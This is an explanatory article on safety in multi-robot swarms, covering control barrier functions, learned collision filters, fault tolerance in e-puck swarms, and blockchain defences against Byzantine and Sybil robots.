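A cautious engineer could have each robot assume that no other robot will brake. The two robots in the example would then need 1.33 metres instead of 0.76, and in a crowd they might hardly move. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) instead fits the barrier condition to what each type of robot can do.

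In *Trust-based Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions for Non-Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Parwana, Mustafa and Panagou, 2022), each robot judges its neighbours by their behaviour. A cooperative neighbour gives priority to safety, an uncooperative one pursues its own task and ignores the other robots, and an adversarial one tries to collide. The robot gives each neighbour a score between −1 and 1, called trust, and updates it continuously, without having to sort neighbours into these classes.

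The robot bases the score partly on the margin by which the neighbour's movement satisfies the barrier condition, assuming the worst movement consistent with the robot's estimate. It also compares the neighbour's direction with the direct path to the neighbour's goal. A neighbour that turns aside to make room gets a higher score. If the robot does not know the neighbour's goal, it can start by assuming that the neighbour is heading straight for the robot.

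A positive score raises the number that corresponds to *γ*, so the robot lets this neighbour come closer before it reacts, while a negative score lowers the number and makes the robot react earlier. Both changes are safe in principle, because the margin is still not allowed to shrink once it reaches zero.

Parwana and colleagues simulated three robots heading to their destinations while an adversary chased one of them and two uncooperative robots crossed their paths. The three strayed far from their routes and failed to arrive when the setting was fixed, but arrived on time without a collision when it was adjustable.

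Parwana and colleagues explain that the adversary's score was positive at first because the initial setting was so cautious that the robot could safely relax it. But an attacker might behave well until the robot lets it come close, and then attack. The proof for the adjustable setting assumes that a robot can accelerate as hard as necessary, which real robots can't do. It also assumes perfect measurements of every robot, so false position reports could undermine it. Parwana and colleagues acknowledge that a robot trapped by surrounding adversaries cannot avoid a collision.

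### Learned filters and a thousand agents

Wang and colleagues could write a formula for *h* because they modelled robots that can accelerate in any direction. A quadcopter has to tilt before it can move sideways, and its thrust is limited, so a suitable formula is much harder to find. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to calculate both the margin and the commands.

GCBF+, developed by Zhang and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, learns from simulations of eight agents. The training program labels a situation safe if the agents avoid collisions for a set period afterwards, usually 32 time steps. It penalises the networks if the margin is negative in a safe situation, is positive in a collision, or shrinks too fast. It also penalises commands that differ from the optimisation problem's solution. Training takes about three hours on a desktop computer,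 and afterwards each agent carries its own copy of the controller.

The networks can process any number of neighbours, so the controller also runs in much larger groups. Zhang and colleagues proved that if a function of this kind satisfies the barrier condition in every situation, it keeps a group of any size safe. But they did not prove that their trained network is such a function.

The researchers tested the method in simulations with up to 1,024 agents and measured its safety rate, the share of agents that do not collide with anything during a run. With more than 1,000 agents, the rate was over 80%, better than the other methods they tested. That is impressive after training with only eight agents, but nearly 200 of the 1,024 could still collide within a run of 4,096 time steps, or about two minutes. The simulated agents also carry on after a collision, whereas a damaged drone might fall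 or get in the way of others.

Crowding explains part of the problem, because the test area stayed the same size as the group grew from 8 to 1,024 agents. In tests with at least 16 times as much space and agents that were easier to control, more than 98% of 1,024 agents avoided collisions and reached their destinations, even among 128 obstacles. A safety rate therefore means little unless researchers also report the density at which they measured it.

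Deadlock remains a problem for learned filters too. *GCBF+* builds on an earlier system described in *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023). In a test with increasing numbers of agents and obstacles, the earlier system's safety rate never fell below 99.12%, but with 128 agents, only 84% stayed safe and reached their goals. With GCBF+, too, fewer agents reached their goals as the area became more crowded. A competing system, trained by rewarding agents for reaching their goals and penalising collisions, got nearly all its agents to their goals but had many more collisions.

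Later systems have improved on some of these results. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses the fact that a conflict between drones stays the same when the whole scene rotates, so the network does not have to learn each orientation separately. With 512 drones, about 90% avoided collisions, compared with less than 78% for the alternatives. (The text gives these figures as collision rates, but the comparison makes sense only if they are the share without collisions.) *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* (2025) instead guides the learning with the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which describes the best course of action in a control problem.

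*Capability-Conditioned Graph Control Barrier Functions for Zero-Shot Safe Navigation* (2026) extends the approach to teams that mix different kinds of robots, which Zhang and colleagues had left for future work. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) uses GCBF+ to control its agents but leaves obstacles out of its tests of large groups, because agents using GCBF+ are known to deadlock around them.

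### Why a measured rate is not a proof

A proof covers every starting position that meets its assumptions, including those that a safety rate misses because researchers never tried them. Zhang and colleagues averaged their safety rate over 96 runs with random starting points and destinations, so a dangerous arrangement that occurs once in 10,000 runs would probably not have appeared.

Zhang and colleagues also flew six real drones in 32 trials without a collision, but by the 3/*n* rule, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 9% of trials.

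Researchers could in principle check the trained network mathematically instead of sampling its behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call this "difficult, if not impossible", because the computation needed can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Garg and colleagues' survey therefore lists learned barrier functions as safe in theory but not in practice.

*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2026) presents a rule based on how long a pursuing neighbour would take to reach an aircraft. The exact rule is proven to work if the pursuer behaves as assumed. To save time, the aircraft estimates this duration with a neural network. The proof no longer applies because the estimate can be too low or too high, and when it is too high the aircraft may react too late. In long simulations without adversaries, collisions were still about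 as rare as with an exact rule based on distance.

The proposed fix is to train the network never to overestimate the time left, which would restore the guarantee and make the aircraft somewhat more cautious. Someone would still have to verify that the trained network never does so, and the guarantee would cover only pursuers that behave as the designers assumed.

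## Robots heading for a light: when one half-broken member holds back the rest

The Robotarium's filter keeps robots apart. Many swarms also have to stay together, and in those a broken robot can disrupt the group without touching another robot.

Alan Winfield co-wrote two papers that tested the claim that swarms are robust because no member is essential. Both papers studied swarms that move towards a beacon, and they found an important exception. Winfield and colleagues still made this claim in 2025.

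### How the swarm finds the beacon

In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield (2013) tested ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled teaching robots that had to reach an infrared beacon at one end of an arena. Each robot could detect whether the beacon's light reached it, but not where the light came from.

Each robot turns away from anything too close. If 2.5 seconds pass without such a turn, it heads for its estimate of the swarm's centre, based on the infrared signals that the other robots flash 80 times a second. A robot in the beacon's light keeps slightly more distance from its neighbours than one in the shade.

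The robots at the front shade those behind them, so the front robots turn away from the rear ones slightly sooner than the rear ones turn away from them. This moves the whole group towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. The movement emerges from these interactions and requires at least five robots.

Winfield and Nembrini (2006), in *Safety in Numbers*, had studied a similar swarm that stays together by radio. Each robot broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours. A robot turns around if it loses contact with another robot and too few of its remaining neighbours can still hear the lost one. The swarm was meant to surround an object, as marine robots might one day surround an oil spill.

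### A dead robot, a blind robot and an anchor

Winfield and Nembrini listed six possible robot faults and worked out how each would affect five behaviours of the swarm, such as staying together or avoiding obstacles. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor one and six were serious. In all six, a robot stopped moving while its radio kept working. They relied mostly on reasoning rather than measurement, and assumed that under 5% of the robots were faulty.

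A robot that loses all power does the least harm. It stops signalling, so the others treat it as an obstacle and drive around it. Its loss matters only if too few working robots remain.

Losing a sensor is also fairly harmless. An e-puck without working infrared sensors may wander off and become a moving obstacle, but in the trials such failures only slowed the swarm. In the radio swarm, a robot that can't detect the beacon makes almost no difference, because the swarm's movement depends on many robots that detect it and many that don't.

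The worst case is a robot whose motors fail while its signals still work. The others still treat it as a member, so when they drift away from it, they correctly follow the rule that holds the swarm together and turn back. Winfield and Nembrini compare the effect to an anchor.

Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately caused these failures in the e-puck swarm and ran each case ten times. They measured the self-repair time, which is how long the last robot of the moving group took to get clear of the failed ones. The baseline is how long the swarm would take to leave a failed robot behind if the failure did not slow the swarm down.

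| Failure | Mean time to get clear | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 s | swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

One dead robot added 59 seconds to the baseline time, too little to distinguish from chance with ten runs and this much variation. One robot with failed motors added more than nine minutes, far more than chance would explain.

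With two partly failed robots, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones. Ten runs is a small sample, so the true breakdown rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%.

### Why adding robots can make the swarm less reliable

If any single robot could do the job alone, the swarm would fail only if all *N* robots failed. Its reliability would be 1 − *p*<sup>*N*</sup>, where *p* is the chance that one robot fails, and each extra robot would help. But a swarm that needs at least *k* working robots has a different reliability. If the robots fail independently and each still works with probability *r*, the chance that at least *k* of them work is

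*R* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *r*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − *i*</sup>, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*.

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* robots from *N*. After a time *t*, *r* is e<sup>−*t*/*M*</sup>, where *M* is the average time before a robot fails. Bjerknes and Winfield had no systematic failure data for e-pucks, so they set *M* to eight hours, a figure that other researchers had found by tracking 13 robots for two years.

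In a swarm of ten robots that needs at least five working, reliability starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes. That is enough time for the swarm to travel about 12 metres.

This version still ignores the anchor effect. In the trials, the swarm always freed itself when one robot in ten had failed motors, but not when two had. Bjerknes and Winfield therefore assumed that a swarm of any size needs 90% of its robots working, so *k* = 0.9*N*.

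A larger swarm also takes longer to free itself. The speed of a swarm of *N* robots is proportional to 1/√*N*, and its diameter is proportional to √*N*. On average, the swarm has to travel half its diameter to leave a failed robot behind, so the time it needs is proportional to *N*. Ten robots took 879 seconds, which gives 87.9 seconds per robot in the model.

For 40 robots, the calculation goes as follows. The swarm needs 40 × 87.9 = 3,516 seconds, or about 59 minutes, to free itself. In that time, each robot has a chance of e<sup>−3,516/28,800</sup> = 0.885 of surviving, since eight hours are 28,800 seconds. On average, 4.6 of the 40 robots fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures. The formula gives a chance of 0.51 that no more than four fail, in line with the reliability of about 0.5 that Bjerknes and Winfield report. The same calculation for other sizes gives these figures:

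| Robots | Time to get free | Average failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 88 min | 10.0 | 6 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 147 min | 26.3 | 10 | below 0.001 |

Doubling the swarm doubles the number of failures it can tolerate. But twice as many robots are at risk for twice as long, so the number of failures roughly quadruples. With more than about 35 robots, the swarm on average loses more members than it can tolerate before it gets free.

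More reliable robots raise the limit on swarm size. If each robot lasts 24 hours on average instead of eight, a swarm can have up to 70 robots instead of 20 with a reliability of about 0.9.

Winfield and Nembrini had used a cruder formula, in which the swarm fails if even one robot's motors fail or if every robot dies:

*R* = (1 − *p*₁)<sup>*N*</sup> − *p*₆<sup>*N*</sup>.

Here *p*₁ is the chance that a robot's motors fail and *p*₆ the chance that it fails completely. With *p*₁ = 0.001 and *p*₆ = 0.1, reliability is highest with three or four robots, too few for the swarm behaviour the researchers wanted. They attached a "health warning" to this result, and their caution was justified, because later trials showed that a swarm can usually break free when one robot's motors fail.

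### How far to believe the model

The table exaggerates the effect of swarm size because its periods differ in length. Ten robots have to last 15 minutes and 40 robots have to last 59. If we treat the same hour as four fresh 15-minute periods for the ten robots, their reliability is about 0.87 rather than 0.97, which is still much better than the 0.51 for 40 robots.

The model also assumes that every failure is of the worst kind, which leaves a robot stationary but still signalling. If only one failure in four did this and the rest were harmless, the limit would rise from about 35 robots to about 140. The time a swarm takes to get free is based on a single measurement, scaled up by distance and speed. The model also leaves out that one failed robot may hold back a swarm of 100 less than a swarm of ten, because more robots are pulling away from it.

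Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that the true figures may be higher or lower. They argue that one counter-example is enough to refute the claim that swarms are robust and scalable by default. They are right, but one counter-example doesn't show how common the problem is. They distinguish teamwork, which requires robots to interact, from parallel work, which each robot could complete alone. If warehouse robots each fetch their own orders, a stationary one may block an aisle, but no rule turns the others back towards it.

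Outside the laboratory, *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes a swarm of robots whose motors often cut out, leaving them stationary or moving in circles. The swarm still performed well overall, but these faults were temporary and the affected robots recovered on their own. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), O'Keeffe studied groups of 5 to 20 robots and found that motor failures barely affected the other robots in open space, unless those robots depended on the failed one or too few robots still worked. The swarm heading for a beacon is an extreme case of such dependence.

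### Robots that check their neighbours

Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that swarms need something like an immune system, with robots that detect failed neighbours and isolate them. If healthy robots could immediately recognise a robot with failed motors and treat it as an obstacle, it would do no more harm than a dead robot. Based on their figures, the time to get free would then fall from 879 seconds to 387. In the model, this alone would raise the limit from about 35 robots to almost 80.

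Half-broken robots are hard to recognise. In *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo had robots flash their lights in synchrony, as some fireflies do, so that a missing flash indicated a dead robot. But a robot with failed motors can keep flashing, so this method would catch complete failure, which is the least harmful kind, and could miss motor failure, which is the worst.

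A more promising approach is to compare what a neighbour does with what it should do. In *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, Millard (2016) had robots simulate their neighbours and compare the simulated behaviour with the actual behaviour. A robot that should have moved half a metre but stayed put would stand out even if its signals were normal. In *A Distributed Approach for Fault Detection in Swarms of Robots*, Carminati, Azzalini and colleagues (2024) instead trained classifiers that each robot can use on its neighbours and itself. In their simulations, these worked well whatever share of the swarm was faulty.

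A detector may still blame the wrong robot, because a healthy e-puck stuck beside a failed one also makes no progress towards the beacon. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, tries to tell the failed robot from the healthy one by having each robot compare the stress from its own malfunctions with the stress from its surroundings. A high share of internal stress marks the robot as the source of the trouble, and a high share of external stress marks it as a victim. This reduced harm to healthy robots in Cui's tests, even when some messages got lost. The method depends on honest signals, which a hostile robot would not send.

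False alarms would reduce the number of real failures the swarm can tolerate. Suppose one robot in a swarm of 100 is faulty, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones. The swarm then isolates about five healthy robots along with the faulty one. If it needs 90 working robots, it can lose only ten, and false alarms have already removed about five.

Faults that come and go are even harder to detect, because a robot may work normally whenever its neighbours check it. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) addresses these faults, but leaves larger swarms and field trials with real robots to future work.

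Once a swarm detects a fault, it has to respond. In *Fault Recovery in Swarm Robotics Systems using Learning Algorithms*, Oladiran (2019) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to choose a recovery strategy for simulated robots heading for a light. The learned choices beat random ones, but random choice is a weak baseline. O'Keeffe prefers to send robots for maintenance before a gradual fault becomes a failure. This did as well as or better than waiting for the failure in almost all tests, but it can't prevent a motor from failing without warning.

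### Training the swarm to cope

A swarm could also learn to work around a faulty robot without identifying it. *Bugs with Features* (2025) presents movement rules that reduce the harm faulty robots do to a moving swarm, and tests them in simulations of 40 robots.

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, make agents malfunction during training so that the rest learn to recover. Random or constant failures can make a team too cautious, so a component called the Switcher chooses which failures to inject. For the e-pucks, this kind of training should focus on motor failures and include few robots that have failed completely. The team can still be unprepared for faults left out of training.

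Sabine Hauert's group at the University of Bristol has applied reinforcement learning to warehouse robots. *Swarm Intelligence* (Schweitzer Online, 2026) lists the group's work on a "fault-robust controller" among the full papers of a June conference in Darmstadt. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Sabine Hauert*, she also leads a project on trustworthy robot swarms for city-scale logistics, which runs until August 2030.

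*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) tests a learned controller called PhySwarm by disabling some of the robots while the swarm forages, passes through a corridor or searches for survivors. In the search task, the remaining robots could redistribute the work of searching, relaying messages and responding. The researchers describe these tests as representative, not as a guarantee for the worst case. Operators most need to know about the worst case, because one kind of failure did far more harm than the others in the e-puck trials.

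### From ten robots to thousands

With a small laboratory swarm, researchers can identify a mechanism such as the anchor effect, cause the same failure repeatedly, and time the recovery. But one failed robot in a group of ten is 10% of the swarm, so they cannot learn from such an experiment what happens when 1% of a thousand robots fail. Those ten failed robots could act as separate anchors or be clustered in one place.

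Taken literally, the model predicts that a swarm of 1,000 robots would need about 24 hours to get free. For even odds of success, each robot would have to run for roughly 230 hours between failures, compared with the eight that Bjerknes and Winfield assumed. But they tested no swarm near this size, and a very large one might leave a small cluster around each anchor and move on, or break into pieces.

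The assumption of independent failures is also riskier in a large swarm. Bjerknes and Winfield suspected that the design of the battery connector, which all ten of their e-pucks shared, made the robots fail more often than the eight-hour figure implies. If rough ground shook those connectors loose in a swarm of a thousand, far more than a tenth of the robots could fail within minutes.

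## Robots that report false data: the Brussels blockchain experiments

An e-puck with failed motors holds back its swarm even if it sends no false messages. In swarms that pool their members' measurements, a robot can also do harm by reporting false data. Engineers call a member that sends wrong or inconsistent information, whether through a fault or on purpose, a Byzantine agent. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

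The term covers both faults and attacks because the other members often can't tell them apart. Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues point out in *Swarm Oracle* (2025) that a robot with a dirty sensor may send the same wrong readings as one that is lying.

Since 2018, Volker Strobel, Eduardo Castelló Ferrer, Alexandre Pacheco and Marco Dorigo have worked in various combinations on one defence against robots that report false data. The work is centred on a laboratory at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Their robots record every report in a shared ledger, and in the later experiments a robot must pay a deposit for each report.

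### How one report can spoil an average

Suppose a robot measures a temperature of 22 degrees and hears 20, 21, 23 and 90 from its four neighbours. The average is

(22 + 20 + 21 + 23 + 90) / 5 = 35.2,

which is far above every honest reading. A bigger lie would move it further, without limit.

Many swarms repeat the averaging until every robot has the same value, which increases the error caused by a false report. If all five robots hear one another and the Byzantine one keeps repeating 90, the honest robots are at 35.2 after one round, 46.2 after two and 82.6 after ten, and they eventually agree on 90.

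A simple remedy is to drop the highest and the lowest neighbour before averaging. The robot then ignores 90 and 20 and gets

(22 + 21 + 23) / 3 = 22.

Whatever the fourth neighbour reports, the result now stays between 21 and 22. The robot drops the report if it is extreme. Otherwise, the report lies between two honest readings and can't shift the result much.

Trimming works only if the designer has guessed the number of Byzantine neighbours correctly. If the neighbour that reported 23 also switches to 90, the robot drops only one of the two 90s and ends up at 44.3. Dropping two readings from each end would leave it with only its own. Trimming also discards accurate readings that are unusual, such as a 90 from a robot that has found a fire.

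### How many Byzantine members a group can survive

The problem is harder if a Byzantine robot can tell different neighbours different things. Suppose robot A tells robot B to turn left, and robot C tells B that A said right. Either C is lying or A gave two different orders, and B can't find out which. With a fourth robot, B can compare three versions of A's order, and the honest robots stay together by following the majority.

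The general limit is that a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* Byzantine ones. It applies when messages are unsigned, so a member can lie about what another told it. It holds even if all members can talk to each other, every message arrives within a known time and each receiver knows who sent it.

Signatures remove this limit if messages arrive on time, because B could ask C to show A's signed order. But robots drive out of radio range, and if a message can take any length of time, the limit returns even with signatures. A group of *n* can't wait for more than *n* − *f* reports, since *f* members may stay silent on purpose. But the missing reports may instead come from honest robots that are slow, so up to *f* of the reports that arrived may be false. The honest reports outnumber the false ones only if *n* − 2*f* > *f*, or *n* > 3*f*.

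Trimming has a different limit, which depends on which robots can communicate with each other. For example, two clusters of five robots might be joined by a single radio link, with every robot in one cluster reading 20 and every robot in the other reading 30. The robot at each end of the link receives one value from outside its cluster and drops it as an extreme, so the clusters never agree, even though no robot reports false data.

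Control theorists have therefore defined a network as *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of robots, at least one group contains a robot with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. If a network with fixed links is (2*f* + 1)-robust, the honest robots converge on a common value within the range of their starting values, provided that each has at most *f* Byzantine neighbours and drops up to *f* values above its own and up to *f* below. With one Byzantine neighbour, this condition requires *r* to be 3, but the two clusters in the example reach only 1.

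### A deposit for every report

Pacheco's doctoral thesis, *Swarm Oracle*, which has the same title as the article, traces how the Brussels work developed. In 2018, Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo simulated robots that had to decide between two options while some of them were Byzantine. In 2020, they compared their method with existing agreement rules. Those rules failed in cases where their method identified and excluded the Byzantine robots. That year, Pacheco, Strobel and Dorigo put a ledger on ten physical robots. *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) reports the largest test.

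Their ledger is a blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, and every robot keeps a copy. The robots sign their entries and group them into blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. The ledger also holds a program, called a smart contract, which every robot runs on the same entries with the same result. A robot can no longer report 20 to one neighbour and 90 to another, because all the robots end up with the same list.

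Bitcoin uses a computing contest to determine who may add a block, but the contest would drain a small robot's battery. Strobel and colleagues instead let every robot in the swarm add blocks, at least 15 seconds apart. In a swarm of 24, each robot could sign at most one block in any 13, so a small group could not write the ledger alone.

The robots were e-pucks with a small added computer. They drove at random over a floor measuring 1.9 by 1.9 metres, made up of 1,444 black and white tiles, and had to estimate what share of the tiles was white. The correct answer was 25%. Each robot checked the colour beneath it once a second and kept a running percentage of white readings.

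Robots could exchange data only within 10 centimetres. On average, a robot was connected to 0.91 others at a time in the swarm of 24, and to 0.24 in a swarm of eight on the same floor. Trimming would have been useless at any one moment, since a robot with one neighbour has too few reports to trim. With the ledger, reports spread as robots meet, and the smart contract can compare them all later.

To submit an estimate, a robot deposits 40 tokens of a digital currency that exists only inside the swarm. When the contract has as many estimates as there are robots, it rejects those too far from the swarm's current estimate and averages the rest. It then returns the deposits of the robots whose estimates it accepted and divides the other deposits equally among them. If the contract accepts 13 of 16 estimates, three robots lose 120 tokens in total, and each of the 13 gains about 9.2.

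Every robot also gets a basic income of 20 tokens at blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that it can start reporting and can recover from an honest mistake. The payments soon become rare. In ten hours, at 15 seconds per block, there are 2,400 blocks and each robot receives 12 payments, or 240 tokens. A robot whose reports never pass can afford only about six reports in that time, while accurate robots keep earning.

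### Nine Byzantine robots out of 24

The Byzantine robots in the main experiment always reported 0% white. This can happen without malice, for example when a robot's wheels spin on a black tile. Strobel and colleagues ran each setting five times with real robots and 20 times in simulation. The plain average in the table is calculated as if every honest robot reported 25%.

| Byzantine robots | Share of the swarm | Error of a plain average | Median error with the ledger |
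|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 points | 0.6 points |
| 3 | 12.5% | 3.1 points | below 2.2 points |
| 6 | 25% | 6.3 points | below 2.1 points |
| 9 | 37.5% | 9.4 points | below 2.2 points |

The ledger reduced the error but did not eliminate it, and the swarm took longer to settle when it had more Byzantine members. Results were similar in simulations where the Byzantine robots reported random numbers. In simulated swarms of up to 120 robots, a quarter of them Byzantine, the median error stayed below 3 points, and a swarm of 120 took less than twice as long to agree as a swarm of eight.

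The 3*f* + 1 rule allows only seven Byzantine robots in a swarm of 24. The experiment with nine does not contradict the rule, because those robots lied only about the floor and still followed the rules for maintaining the ledger. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can trust the ledger if an attacker controls more than half of the robots.

Sources differ on how far an estimate may be from the swarm's before the contract discards it. Strobel and colleagues give the limit as 20 percentage points, but *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, a 2026 paper from the same laboratory, gives it as 10. Only the lower figure fits the results. The contract discards nothing in the first round, so with nine Byzantine robots the first average is about 15.6%. Under a 20-point limit, the contract would have accepted their reports of 0%, and they would have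 kept their deposits and their influence.

By the same arithmetic, the experiment came close to failing with its limit of 10 points. Nine Byzantine robots put an accurate report 9.4 points from the first average, just inside the limit. Ten would put it 10.4 points away, and the contract would start rejecting accurate reports along with false ones. The 2026 paper describes a similar failure in a swarm that was half Byzantine at the start, where honest robots that joined later could not bring the estimate back to the true value.

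### Lies that stay within the limit

A Byzantine robot that always reports 0% is easy to catch. The 2026 paper also simulates "smart" Byzantine robots, which look up the swarm's current estimate and report 9 percentage points less. The contract accepts and pays for these reports, so the deposit no longer deters false reporting.

The damage is limited as long as most robots are honest. If a share *s* of the reports is always 9 points below the swarm's estimate *m* and the rest are at 25%, the estimate settles where

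*m* = 25(1 − *s*) + *s*(*m* − 9), which gives *m* = 25 − 9*s*/(1 − *s*).

When a quarter of the reports are false, the swarm's estimate is 3 points too low, and when a third are false, it is 4.5 points too low. Errors of this size hardly matter when the estimate is about floor tiles. But if the swarm were estimating a safe distance from a crowd, an attacker could shorten that distance by a predictable amount without ever losing a deposit.

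Strobel and colleagues suggest that robots first submit a coded fingerprint of their estimate and reveal the estimate only after every robot has submitted its fingerprint. An attacker could no longer adjust its lie to the others' reports in the same round, but it could still base the lie on the last published estimate. The extra step also makes every round longer.

### Twelve robots and four attackers

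Pacheco and colleagues designed a stricter system and attacked it in four ways. Twelve robots had to agree on the colour of a landmark, using cheap cameras that often misjudged colours. Some attackers voted for the wrong landmark, some refused to vote, some did both, and some blocked the other robots' cameras.

The robots again stake tokens, which now also determine how much each vote counts. A decision requires deposits from two-thirds of the available stake. Attackers with slightly less than a third of the tokens could block every decision by staying silent if the threshold were higher, and could decide alone if it were lower, because they could then supply more than half of the required deposits.

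In 160 runs with one to four real attackers, the swarm never agreed on a wrong answer. One or two attackers increased the time to reach agreement by less than 50%, but three or four increased it sharply. In longer simulations, dishonest and inactive robots gradually lost their tokens, and the average time to reach agreement fell from 6 minutes to 3.7.

The attackers won in five of the 400 long simulations and ended up with more than 60% of the tokens. All 400 had four attackers among 12 robots, one more than the 3*f* + 1 rule permits. Four attackers and one honest robot with a bad colour reading make a majority of the eight needed for a decision. Pacheco and colleagues left the five runs out of their graphs because the system was not designed for that situation. An operator would most want to see these runs, because they show that the reward for accurate reports can make a successful attacker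 richer. With a failure rate of about 1%, the 40 real runs with four attackers could easily have included no failures.

The robots that attacked physically were hard to penalize. Three or four of them could form a wall in front of the landmark, and they lost tokens more slowly than robots that reported false data and withheld votes. Pacheco and colleagues call protection against physical attacks an open problem.

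### The oracle problem

A ledger can prove that robot 7 reported a clear path at 14:05 and that nobody has altered the entry since, but not that the path was clear. Pacheco's thesis calls this the oracle problem, where an "oracle" is any outside source that supplies a blockchain with facts. One of Pacheco's examples is a contract that pays landowners for preserving a forest. The computers on the network can all check the payment, but they can't check from the ledger whether the trees are still standing.

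The Brussels solution is to send several robots to look and to accept what the majority report. This works if the robots make different mistakes. If all but one have a ground sensor that reads wet white tiles as black, they will agree on a wrong number, and the robot with the better sensor will lose its deposit. Pacheco and colleagues want the robots to come from different owners partly because robots with the same design can have the same bias.

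Honest robots can also disagree because they have been in different places. In the 2026 paper, grouping the white tiles in two corners instead of scattering them made the robots' estimates vary much more and made accurate robots more likely to look Byzantine. Even with the scattered tiles used in 2023, two honest robots in one long run earned far fewer tokens than the rest because their first reports, based on only a few readings, were inaccurate.

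The method therefore suits quantities that every robot can measure and that hardly change. Strobel and colleagues concede that a single robot could have estimated the share of white tiles alone, though no one could then have detected a false report. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) describe earlier research as proof-of-concept work tailored to one task and setting, and propose a more general contract. Hazards are much harder to handle, because the first robot to detect a child on the road reports something that no other robot has seen, and a rule that follows the majority would discard the warning.

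The ledger is more useful after an accident, because any surviving robot carries the whole swarm's record of reports. It could serve as the kind of black box that Hunt and Hauert wanted for their harbour robots. The same record would also help a thief who captured one robot learn what the swarm had measured.

### One attacker with many names

All these limits depend on counting members, so an attacker can get around them by pretending to be several members, which is called a Sybil attack. In the temperature example, suppose the robot that reports 90 sends the message under three names. The honest robot receives 20, 21, 23, 90, 90 and 90, drops the lowest value and one of the 90s, and gets 49.2.

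The 2023 experiment prevented Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many robots, by using a fixed list of robots, each with its own digital key. A company that owns its whole fleet can do the same. This is harder when robots from several owners come and go, because someone has to decide who gets a key. According to Pacheco's thesis, designing admission rules that resist these attacks is still an open challenge, and proposed solutions have not yet been tested on real robots. Bitcoin's computing contest would not help, because a powerful computer could win it while posing as many robots.

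In the 2026 paper, the swarm votes members out. Each robot lists its suspects, and the contract expels any robot on at least half of the lists. Newcomers can't vote until they have contributed a set number of valid estimates. In one simulation, two Byzantine robots joined for every robot that the swarm expelled. With a probation of one estimate, the Byzantine share reached 100%. With ten estimates, it rose as high as 80% but fell below a third by the end.

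A probation period clearly helps, but the swarm had a Byzantine majority for part of that test, and it recovered during the final 15 minutes, when no new attackers joined. The robots also voted out some honest members. The simulation admitted newcomers only at a controlled rate, a limit that an attacker with a thousand false identities would try to overcome.

### Too slow to prevent a collision

The ledger used little of the robots' capacity. In a simulated swarm of 120, each robot sent about 2 kilobytes a second on average, less than 1% of what its Wi-Fi could carry, and the ledger grew to 74 megabytes in ten hours. On real robots, the ledger used about a quarter of the processor. Drones that share a crowded radio channel may have less bandwidth to spare.

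Time is the bigger obstacle. Two robots approaching each other at a combined 1.5 metres per second get 22.5 metres closer in the 15 seconds between blocks, and the robots in the Robotarium example needed only 0.56 metres to brake. Pacheco has used blocks 2 seconds apart to coordinate robots that collect resources, but the two approaching robots would still get 3 metres closer in that time. Shorter intervals also mean more radio traffic and more conflicting versions of the ledger.

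Producing a block only starts the process of reaching agreement, which took minutes in the landmark experiments. If the swarm splits into groups that can't communicate with each other, it may stop producing blocks altogether. Strobel and colleagues therefore suggest that robots handle urgent data locally, and Pacheco would reserve the ledger for high-level and security-critical decisions. A swarm could use the ledger to agree on which areas are closed or which members to expel, but each robot still needs its own sensors and a rule like the Robotarium's to avoid its neighbours.

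### Checking where a message comes from

A robot that has to act quickly could instead judge a message by physical evidence. *How Physicality Enables Cy-Trust* (Gil, Yemini and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to do this. It uses "cy-trust" for a number expressing how far one machine should trust another, or the data it sends. According to *Do You Trust Me?*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the work, the number runs from 0 to 1 and could draw on sensors, context, network behaviour and past experience.

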